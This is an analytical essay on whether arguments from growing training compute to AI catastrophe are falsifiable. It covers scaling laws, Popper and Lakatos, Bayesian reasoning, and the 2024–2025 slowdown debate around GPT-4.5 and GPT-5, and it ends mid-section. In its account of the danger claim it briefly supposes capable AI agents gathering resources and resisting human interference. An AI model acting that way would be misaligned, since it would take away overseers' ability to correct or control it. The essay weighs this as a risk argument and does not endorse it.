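# Can arguments from AI's growing compute to catastrophic risk be proved wrong? The falsifiability dispute after the pretraining slowdown

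## The argument from growing compute to dangerous AI, and what it means to test it

The compute argument for AI risk starts from the growing amount of calculation used to train AI systems. It holds that more calculation makes the systems more capable, that they will eventually surpass people at every intellectual task, and that such systems would probably do irreparable harm. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, credits a closely related argument with helping to move philanthropic money away from global health and towards the prevention of AI disasters. Critics complain that the compute argument's supporters can fit any news to it, and this complaint has grown louder since reports in late 2024 of weaker returns from large training runs. To judge the complaint, we need an exact statement of the argument and some idea of what counts as a test.

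Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model for reasoning and particular tasks, using methods such as reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at about the human level, though definitions vary. A superintelligence would far surpass the best human minds in practically every field.

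### The five links

Laid out in order, the compute chain has five links:

1. Training compute keeps growing.
2. More compute lowers a model's prediction error.
3. Lower prediction error brings useful capability.
4. Capability reaches the automation of AI research, and then superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines steps different writers defend separately, and a person can accept some steps while rejecting others. If any step fails, the argument does not establish its conclusion, although superintelligence could still arrive in a way that depends little on compute.

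Links one to four are pace claims, because together they determine when AI reaches a given capability. Link five is a danger claim: it concerns how likely catastrophe is if AI reaches that capability, whenever that is. If the catastrophe would follow soon after superintelligence, the two kinds of claim combine by multiplication:

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(superintelligence by year T) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

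In a hypothetical case, someone who puts the first factor at 50 percent and the second at 20 percent should put the probability of catastrophe by year T at 10 percent. Bad news for AI companies might cut the first factor to 25 percent, which would lower the product to 5 percent but leave the second factor at 20 percent. The two factors aren't fully separate, since a slower arrival might give people more time to make the systems safe. But someone can be badly wrong about one and right about the other, because forecasting dates and judging danger require different evidence.

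### From compute to prediction error

The first link can be tested mostly by counting. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. This growth depends heavily on money. Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen only about 49 percent a year since 2023, so the link could fail for financial reasons even if the science did not change.

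Link two rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error as a function of compute, model size or data. Researchers measure the error as "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. In the basic form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out, the law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute and E is the error that extra compute does not remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible error.

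Suppose a = 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by the same percentage, so an error of 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71 after compute has grown a thousandfold. Each reduction is smaller than the one before and uses ten times as much compute.

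Two early fits made these laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the trend held across eight orders of magnitude. Their formula set E, the floor on loss, to zero, so a tenfold increase in compute cut the entire loss by about 11 percent. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must do so before loss reaches zero.

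Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a floor of 1.69, with separate terms for model size N (the number of adjustable parameters) and training data D (counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads):

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training data (D), so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more data. When developers split the budget optimally, the exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 combine into αβ/(α+β), or about 0.154. This exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor.

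| Fit | Floor E | Exponent a | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 11% off the whole loss | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 30% off the part above the floor | about 90 times |

The second row is much less encouraging than it looks. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute would reduce that 0.25 to about 0.17, lowering the total loss by about 4 percent.

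So the exponent means little without the floor that goes with it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the gap between the two compute exponents to the 2020 study's lack of a floor, its smaller models and its omission of some parameters from the count. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, refitted one set of runs under different limits on the floor and got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074. Two power-law terms fitted their runs better than one, with exponents of about 0.2 for the early, steep gains and about 0.03 for the later, gradual ones. Anyone who wants to show that returns have weakened has to specify the curve used for comparison.

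The scaling law itself describes diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that halving the loss on the 2020 graphs takes a million times the compute, and calls this a proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Progress still looked fast because compute was growing so quickly. If compute grows fivefold each year, an exponent of 0.05 cuts the reducible error by about 8 percent a year for as long as spending sustains that growth. A report that the latest tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by less than the previous one is therefore consistent with the law. A training run would contradict the law if its loss landed clearly above the curve that researchers had fitted beforehand.

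Even then there would be room for argument, because scaling laws are "empirical regularities", in Zhao's phrase, that hold while the model design, data mixture and training method stay comparable across runs. The trend can break if good data runs short, the hardware regime changes, or researchers switch to tests that reward a different kind of behaviour.

### From prediction error to superintelligence

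Link three connects loss to the tasks people want done, and this relation is less regular. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They first predicted loss from compute, then used loss to predict accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Both stages worked, and the second also held for outside models such as Llama 3. But the result depended on how they posed the questions. Scale explained 28 percent of the variation in loss when the models picked a letter, and 68 percent when the researchers scored the full text of each answer. Their own training runs were also about five million times smaller than Grok 4's, and an exam score is only an indirect measure of useful work.

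Zhao also notes that loss can fall smoothly while a pass-or-fail score jumps, and that a benchmark can top out while loss is still improving. A sudden jump or plateau on one test is therefore weak evidence about the underlying trend.

Two measures are designed to avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for comparing models over time. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so that a model gains more by doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI intends only the differences between scores to be meaningful, with a ten-point gain being equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The other measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.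 A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Link four has the longest history. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In its essay, Forethought connects the idea to compute, suggesting that scaling, however inefficient, might improve AI systems just enough for them to start improving themselves.

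Thorstad doubts that the growth would last. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and ordinary exponential growth would produce them slowly. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same rise takes under 18 months. Thorstad objects that good ideas tend to become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up the regular doubling known as Moore's law only by using more labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. There is also the precedent of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which extrapolated the growth of its day and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

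These objections apply most strongly to the fast version of link four. Most of them don't rule out a gradual climb to superintelligence over several decades, which would still complete the link later, so the fast version is a pace claim.

Link five concerns what would follow if superintelligence were built. In Thorstad's summary of Bostrom's account, things going badly would mean that artificial agents had the power to make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will. Scaling laws give no evidence about whether the agents would use that power. The case for link five draws instead on the claims that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a capable agent reason to gather resources and resist interference.

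### What it takes to test a claim

The usual starting point is the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Popper later illustrated how a theory can fail this test with the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. He thought Alfred Adler's psychology could explain both equally well, since the first man could be said to need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's followers saw this ability to explain opposite behavior as a strength, but Popper considered it a weakness. He contrasted Adler's theory with Einstein's, which predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun and could have been contradicted by observations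 of the 1919 eclipse.

The claim "Superintelligence will arrive some day" has a form that Popper singled out as unfalsifiable, because it may still come true however long people wait. A claim with a rate and a date, such as "Training compute will grow at least fourfold every year until 2030", could fail next year. A staked prediction is a dated, written forecast specific enough for an outcome to show it wrong. A vague theory can become testable once its holders attach staked predictions to it.

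A failed prediction seldom settles whether a theory is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Scientists need auxiliary assumptions to draw a prediction from a theory, and when the prediction fails they can blame one of those. Astronomers did so in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it should be. The compute chain also depends on many auxiliary assumptions. If a model with ten times the compute disappoints, the cause may be poor data, a bad training recipe or a benchmark on which earlier models already scored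 near the maximum. Any of these could be the true explanation, so people who offer one are not necessarily arguing in bad faith.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked alongside Popper, proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones in a 1970 essay on research programmes. The revised theory must make new predictions, and at least some of them must come true. The proposal of Neptune met this test. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

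One repair in the history of scaling laws passes this test. The 2020 fit implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the fit so that both grow equally. They then made a risky prediction that a model a quarter of the size of Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, would outperform it if trained with the same compute on four times the data. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. This supports link two and, so far as exams measure anything useful, link three, but it has no bearing on the other links.

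Popper's and Lakatos's tests are pass or fail, while most news about AI shifts the odds only a little. The likelihood ratio measures the size of the shift. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. Suppose a woman wakes up thinking there is a one in five chance that it rained overnight, then sees that the street is wet. The probability of a wet street is 95 percent if it rained and 10 percent if it did not, because the council sometimes washes the road. The ratio is therefore 9.5. Multiplying her earlier odds of 1 to 4 by 9.5 gives 9.5 to 4, or a probability of about 70 percent. If the street had been dry, the ratio would have been 5 percent over 90 percent, or one eighteenth, and rain would have become very unlikely.

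Wet ground and dry ground cannot both be evidence of rain. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible observations add up to one, so if some observations favour a hypothesis, others must count against it. If progress could be fast, steady or slow, for example, two of those results can favour the same hypothesis only if the third counts against it.

The same piece of news can have a different ratio for each claim, so it can change the odds of the pace claim without changing those of the danger claim. A disappointing year might be three times as probable if superintelligence is decades away as if it is five years away, which gives a ratio of three in favour of the longer wait. The same year might be equally probable whether superintelligence, once built, would be deadly or harmless. The ratio for the danger claim is then one, so its odds don't change.

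## The charge that both fast and slow progress are read as danger

More than a year before the first reports of a slowdown, critics were asking what could count against fears about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) asked people who believe that AI may kill everyone what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was close. By his account, they mostly gave no answer except that nobody can prove AI won't kill everyone.

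He disputed the danger claim but accepted much of the pace claim. Elsewhere in the essay he expected AI to improve very quickly if people allow it, and to help with everything from curing diseases to travelling between the stars. He rejected the idea that a machine could come to want anything, calling it a category error, and wrote that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, the danger claim can be rejected without any observation. But the usual argument for danger requires only a machine that pursues some goal very capably, whether or not it is alive.

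By the end of 2024 the complaint had shifted to the pace of progress. In November Bloomberg reported that new models from the leading AI companies were falling short of their developers' hopes, and Brian Chau, a campaigner against AI regulation, responded in his newsletter, From the New World. In *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* he accused "AI Doomers", a common pejorative for people who fear catastrophe from AI, of suddenly declaring diminishing returns "obvious" and moving the goalposts. He also recalled arguments from around 2022 at conferences of effective altruists, whose movement funds a good deal of AI safety work. People there would tell him that scaling would go on indefinitely, perhaps ending in an intelligence explosion. When he cited published evidence of slowdowns, they would ask what would happen if AI began to improve itself or became a new species. He concluded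 that evidence had little effect on their worldview.

The next round of the dispute followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which met widespread disappointment. Two days later David Sacks, Donald Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the doomer narratives were wrong. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He praised strong improvements in quality and price and did not call progress slow. He also allowed that the race could still change.

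Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, more bluntly called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". The remark appears in Mowshowitz (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a long rebuttal by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter and takes the risk of extinction seriously. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now doubted that AGI would come this decade. Marcus argued that much needed rethinking as a result. The founders of the start-up Mechanize returned to Andreessen's theme in an essay on unfalsifiable stories of doom.

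### Four accusations

It is easy to hear all this as one complaint. It contains at least four, and each needs different evidence:

1. Proponents never made a prediction that could fail.
2. They made a prediction and reinterpreted it afterwards.
3. They count opposite outcomes as support.
4. They want the same policy whatever happens.

| Critic | Target | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | The danger claim | Nobody has offered a testable prediction |
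| Chau | Indefinite scaling | Proponents reinterpreted their prediction, and evidence does not move them |
| Sacks | A fast take-off with one dominant model | The prediction failed |
| Krishnan | AGI soon | The prediction failed |
| Marcus | AGI by 2027 | The prediction slipped, and policy should change to match |

Sacks and Krishnan make none of the four accusations. They say that a prediction failed, which presupposes that it was falsifiable. No claim can be both unfalsifiable and proved wrong, so a critic who says both things about "the doomers" must have two claims in mind. These may be separate claims, such as a forecast of AGI by 2027 and a belief that superintelligence would be deadly, or a definite forecast that failed and a vaguer one that its holders retreated to.

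Chau needs a reading like this because he calls the movement entirely unscientific but also speaks of its false prophecies. A reader could check for the retreat he describes by comparing what a named person wrote before and after the news. But his essay names nobody who retreated, and it quotes only one word from them, "obvious". Calling diminishing returns obvious in November 2024 was not in itself a retreat, because the 2020 scaling law already described them. It would have been a retreat for someone who had forecast that each new generation of models would bring as large a jump as the last.

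A better-documented case of reinterpretation comes from an optimist whose original and revised predictions are both on record. Mowshowitz quotes Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, predicting that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. Calacanis later responded to a video of the prediction by writing that the idea would be uncontroversial in 2035 and that the transition would be well under way by 2030.

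The accusation that proponents made no prediction is too broad, because at least one has predicted the pace of AI progress. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has publicly forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, counts the forecast as wrong if AI systems at the start of July 2027 clearly cannot do the kinds of work Anthropic described. At a minimum, the systems should be able to automate AI research almost completely, which employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily. The forecast is therefore a testable prediction about pace, but it does not help answer Andreessen's questions, which were about danger.

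### Whose predictions failed in August 2025?

Sacks's post names no doomer either, so the fair comparison is with what prominent doomers had published. In some older accounts of the intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's, a single project gaining a decisive lead was a serious possibility, and close competition counts somewhat against those accounts. But *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, sets the runaway phase of self-improvement in 2027. In its story, several rival models, one of them free to download, match the leading company's public model in early 2026. A reader of that scenario would have expected a cluster of similar models in August 2025.

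In *AI #129* (2025), Mowshowitz complains that Sacks was declaring victory because certain consequences had not appeared, when the events that would cause them had not happened yet either. This is a fair defence of anyone who expected the leader to pull away only once AI could do AI research, but a weaker defence of people who expected a runaway leader sooner. Mowshowitz concedes that competition was closer than one would have expected.

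Krishnan's claim depends on what "imminent" means. Mowshowitz grants that GPT-5 was good evidence against AGI within six months, perhaps even a year, but he thinks it proved very little beyond that. Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking, but as Mowshowitz points out, he put AGI 8 to 15 years away when pressed, and plenty of people would call that soon.

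*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, from Transformer's weekly newsletter on AI policy, reports that GPT-5 landed on the existing exponential trend in the time-horizon graph kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. People who had forecast by extending that trend therefore had no reason to change their dates much. GPT-5 was also a refinement rather than a much bigger model, so it was a poor test of what more pretraining would do. Anyone who had expected GPT-5 itself to be AGI was wrong, but hardly anyone had put that prediction in writing.

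### What SB 1047 assumed

Chau's most checkable claim is that the doomers' failed attempt to restrict AI rested on the exact premise that scaling would never reach diminishing returns. The only bill his essay names is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to versions of them modified at great expense. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, submit to outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. In the bill's opening findings, legislators warned that future AI might help people create such weapons if it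 was not properly controlled. They did not forecast how capability would grow with compute. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold.

For these rules to make sense, supporters had to believe that some models costing more than $100 million might be capable of critical harm. That belief is compatible with diminishing returns, because shrinking improvements can still add up to a dangerous capability. If returns had fallen so far that no company would spend $100 million on a training run, the bill would have covered no new models.

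Chau is partly right. A compute threshold is a sensible way to pick out risky models only if compute roughly tracks dangerous capability. Newsom doubted this in his veto message, although his worry was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Supporters also expected the next models to be stronger. In August 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in favour of the bill, citing severe risks from the next generation of AI. Their case would have been weaker if that generation had been no better than the last. They were relying on progress continuing for some time, a much weaker assumption than progress without diminishing returns.

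### Why opposite results cannot both raise the risk

Counting opposite outcomes as support for the same claim is a mistake in reasoning, whatever later turns out to be true of AI. In a notorious case from 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because it suggested they were waiting to act together. Sabotage would have alarmed him too, so no observation could have reassured him.

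The rule he broke is the one that stops wet and dry ground from both being evidence of rain. Suppose someone is wondering whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and news is due on whether scaling has continued or stalled. If AGI does arrive by then, it arrives either in a world where scaling continued or in one where it stalled. Adding the two cases gives

P(AGI) = P(continues) × P(AGI | continues) + P(stalls) × P(AGI | stalls)

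where the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is what the person believes before the news. The right side is an average of what the person would believe after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. An average cannot lie below all the numbers that go into it, so if one report would raise the probability of AGI, the other must lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the danger claim, named this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in 2007.

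Take some invented numbers. Before the news, a person gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.40. She thinks there is a 0.60 chance that scaling continues, and if it does she will raise her probability of AGI to 0.50. Her probability after a stall is then no longer a free choice:

0.40 = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × P(AGI | stalls)

The first product is 0.30, which leaves 0.10 for the second, so P(AGI | stalls) must be 0.25. If AGI is coming by 2030, continued scaling is 1.5 times as probable as it would be otherwise, and a stall is half as probable.

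Suppose she also gives a 0.20 chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030, whether scaling continues or stalls. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AGI by 2030 starts at 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08. Continued scaling raises it to 0.10 and a stall lowers it to 0.05. A 0.05 chance of catastrophe is still high, so she can remain very worried after a stall without being inconsistent. But she can't consistently become more worried after a stall if continued scaling would also have made her more worried.

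The size of the drop depends on how confident she was. Suppose she had put the chance of continued scaling at 0.95, so that its arrival would raise her probability of AGI only from 0.40 to 0.41. A stall would then have to cut it to 0.21. If the people Chau argued with were as sure of indefinite scaling as he remembers, convincing evidence of a slowdown should have lowered their estimates sharply, and answering it with new hypotheticals was a mistake. It was a lesser mistake than Warren's, however, because Chau doesn't describe anyone who became more afraid on hearing of a slowdown, only people who didn't change their minds.

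The rule can also be used to measure how much Sacks's observation counts. Suppose someone gave a fast take-off a 30 percent chance, with 5 percentage points of that for a runaway leader being visible by August 2025. No such leader appeared, so their estimate should fall to about 26 percent, which is some evidence against a fast take-off but hardly enough to call the prediction "wrong".

In *AI #129*, one proponent, Mowshowitz, comes close to treating slow progress as a sign of danger. Sceptics point out that nobody can say exactly how developers will take the remaining steps to AGI, and he answers that this is what one would expect if AI were about to speed up AI research and find those steps itself. That may be true, but one would expect the same if progress were about to stall, so the likelihood ratio is near one and the observation supports neither side. In the same discussion he writes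 that he would very much welcome a plateau in capabilities, which suggests that he does not see one as a sign of danger.

Others more plainly read slow progress as good news. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. It includes the view that humanity is probably safe if it reaches 2050 without having handed the planet over to AI or caused some other huge disaster. Campaigning for slower progress would be pointless without some such belief. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also changes its forecast in the direction the rule requires. It judges AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than before because progress in 2025, though a little faster than the historical rate, fell well short of the very fast progress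 that had seemed possible.

One argument is easy to mistake for reading both fast and slow progress as danger. After GPT-5, Transformer warned that talk of a slowdown could give officials a false sense of security, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* (2025) made much the same case. Both thought progress was still fast and worried about the mistaken belief that it had slowed. Their argument would be evasive if no measurement could have changed their minds, but Transformer cited METR's trend, which could have come out differently.

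### When slower progress changes the danger

So far the 0.20 has stayed fixed, but there is no good reason why it should. A slowdown might give researchers longer to learn how to control AI and governments longer to make rules, which would lower the figure. It might also make people complacent. If progress stalled and a new method then restarted it, developers might by then own so much computing hardware that capability would leap ahead with little warning, which would raise the figure.

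The table uses the same probabilities of AGI as before and changes only the danger after a stall. If scaling continues, the danger given AGI is still 0.20.

| Danger given AGI, after a stall | Risk before the news | Risk if scaling continues | Risk if scaling stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (time well used) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 (some risk of a jump) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
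| 0.50 (a jump very likely to go badly) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

In the third row, a stall makes AGI more dangerous if AGI arrives, but the overall risk still falls because AGI by 2030 is much less likely. A stall raises the overall risk only if the danger from AGI after a stall exceeds 0.40, twice its original value. Someone may sincerely hold the view in the last row, but they must then find continued scaling reassuring, since it lowers the risk from 0.11 to 0.10. Anyone who takes a stall as a sign of a dangerous jump to come, and then takes the next strong model as a sign of danger too, is reasoning as Warren did.

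These figures stop at 2030, and most people who fear AI are thinking further ahead. According to MIRI, Kokotajlo has indicated that he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before. Suppose, for simplicity, that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and that the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 if it arrives before 2030 and 0.10 if it arrives later. If the risk over all time is 0.14 before any news about scaling, continued scaling raises it to 0.15 and a stall lowers it to 0.125. A person with these beliefs would change their estimate only slightly after a year of disappointing models, because a stall mostly delays the danger and removes only a little of it. To a critic, that small change might look like a refusal to learn.

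### The same policy whatever happens

Small shifts like these also explain why a policy demand might not change. A householder who learns that the risk of fire is half what she thought may still want insurance. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, arguing that moving the median date for AGI from 6 years away to 15 makes little difference to what people should do now. Greenblatt says a rise from 20 to 50 percent in the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years should matter. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that people who put the chance of disaster anywhere between 10 and 90 percent should mostly act the same way.

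A commenter under the essay was not persuaded. Funders had told this person several times that they would not support work on genetically enhancing human intelligence because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. If so, the commenter argued, those funders should care a great deal whether the chance of AGI within twenty years is 90 percent or 40 percent. This is a good objection, because slow projects are worth funding only if there is time for them. Anyone choosing between projects therefore needs an estimate of when AGI will arrive, even if someone deciding whether to worry at all does not.

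An unchanging demand is suspicious mainly when its supporters can't name a probability at which they would drop it, and that applies to both sides. In August 2025 Sacks based his argument on the strength of competition among American companies. By July 2026 he was citing the strength of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to argue that America should let companies innovate without asking permission and deal with risks in a targeted way. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had championed the same prescription for years. Five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks could answer the suspicion as Greenblatt does, by naming the news that would persuade him to support such a power.

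## What slowed in 2024 and 2025, and what happened next

In November 2024 people began to say that scaling was breaking down, and they meant very different things by it. Leon Lang, an AI safety researcher, listed six of them:

1. The error curve bends, so that extra compute and data cut a model's loss by less than the fitted scaling law predicts.
2. Loss falls on schedule, but the models get no better at useful tasks.
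3. The models do get better, but so slowly that developers should spend the money on something else.
4. One of these problems persists even when developers add better data, including synthetic data (text that AI models write).
5. No kind of model gains much from a scale-up, and that includes reasoning models and agents that operate a computer.
6. Nothing that companies can scale up in the next two or three years will succeed well enough to justify the next computing clusters, at around $100 billion each.

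If added compute stopped reducing prediction error at the expected rate, the compute chain would break at the link between compute and prediction error. If prediction error kept falling but usefulness didn't improve, the chain would break at the next link, between prediction error and usefulness. Poor value for money would leave both links intact but threaten the growth of compute, because companies would eventually stop paying for it. Only the last two items would justify a headline announcing the end of scaling.

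Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, later proposed a coarser division that is easier to apply. He separates the scaling laws, the yearly growth in the compute that developers spend on pretraining, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute. Ord is sceptical about scaling, but he thinks the laws may well hold unchanged. He thinks yearly compute growth for leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. The value of each tenfold increase has also dropped, possibly because developers have already used all the books and have little left to add except material like Reddit comments. He estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, and he leaves open whether the decline is permanent. His estimate excludes gains from better methods at the same scale, which he attributes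 to adding researchers.

### The reports of November 2024

Reports from three news organisations started the argument within a week. On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, beat GPT-4 by a much smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, such as coding. Two days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most responsible for its belief in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations, and that Anthropic's large model Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule and had improved less than its size and cost warranted.

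Apart from Sutskever, the sources were mostly anonymous employees. They described disappointment with what the models could do in practice, but none of the three articles showed that loss had departed from the scaling laws. Bloomberg mentioned a shortage of fresh, high-quality text. If that was the cause, the laws could still hold for any developer who found more of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the next day that "there is no wall", without specifying what kind of limit he meant.

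### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million tokens sent to the model, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer platform less than five months later. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* he calls that "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

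Judging how much GPT-4.5 gained from additional compute requires knowing how much was used to train it, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about three times its figure of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. But it inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from the model's benchmark scores, by estimating how much compute a typical model would need to match them. That estimate can't be used to test whether more compute raised the scores, because it assumes that scores rise with compute.

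A separate estimate avoids this circular reasoning. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used evidence including satellite images of an Arizona data centre to estimate that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed, a common rule of thumb, the run used between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times as much as GPT-4.

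GPT-4.5 scored like a model trained with between a ninth and a half of the compute it probably used, which is a rough measure of how far it fell short of expectations. A shortfall of half is within the average error of Epoch AI's method, which estimates compute from scores and is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute is known. If a ninth is right, OpenAI got far less from each unit of compute than its rivals did.

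GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because of what they compared it with. It was a large improvement on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but it looked poor next to smaller, newer models that benefited from two years of better methods. The scaling law predicted only a modest cut in loss from ten times the compute, and outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 achieved it because OpenAI has not published the model's loss. The evidence fits the complaint that the model was poor value for money, but it doesn't help settle whether loss has stopped falling as the scaling law predicts.

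### Why GPT-5 was smaller

By mid-2025 OpenAI had found a better use for its money than larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last.

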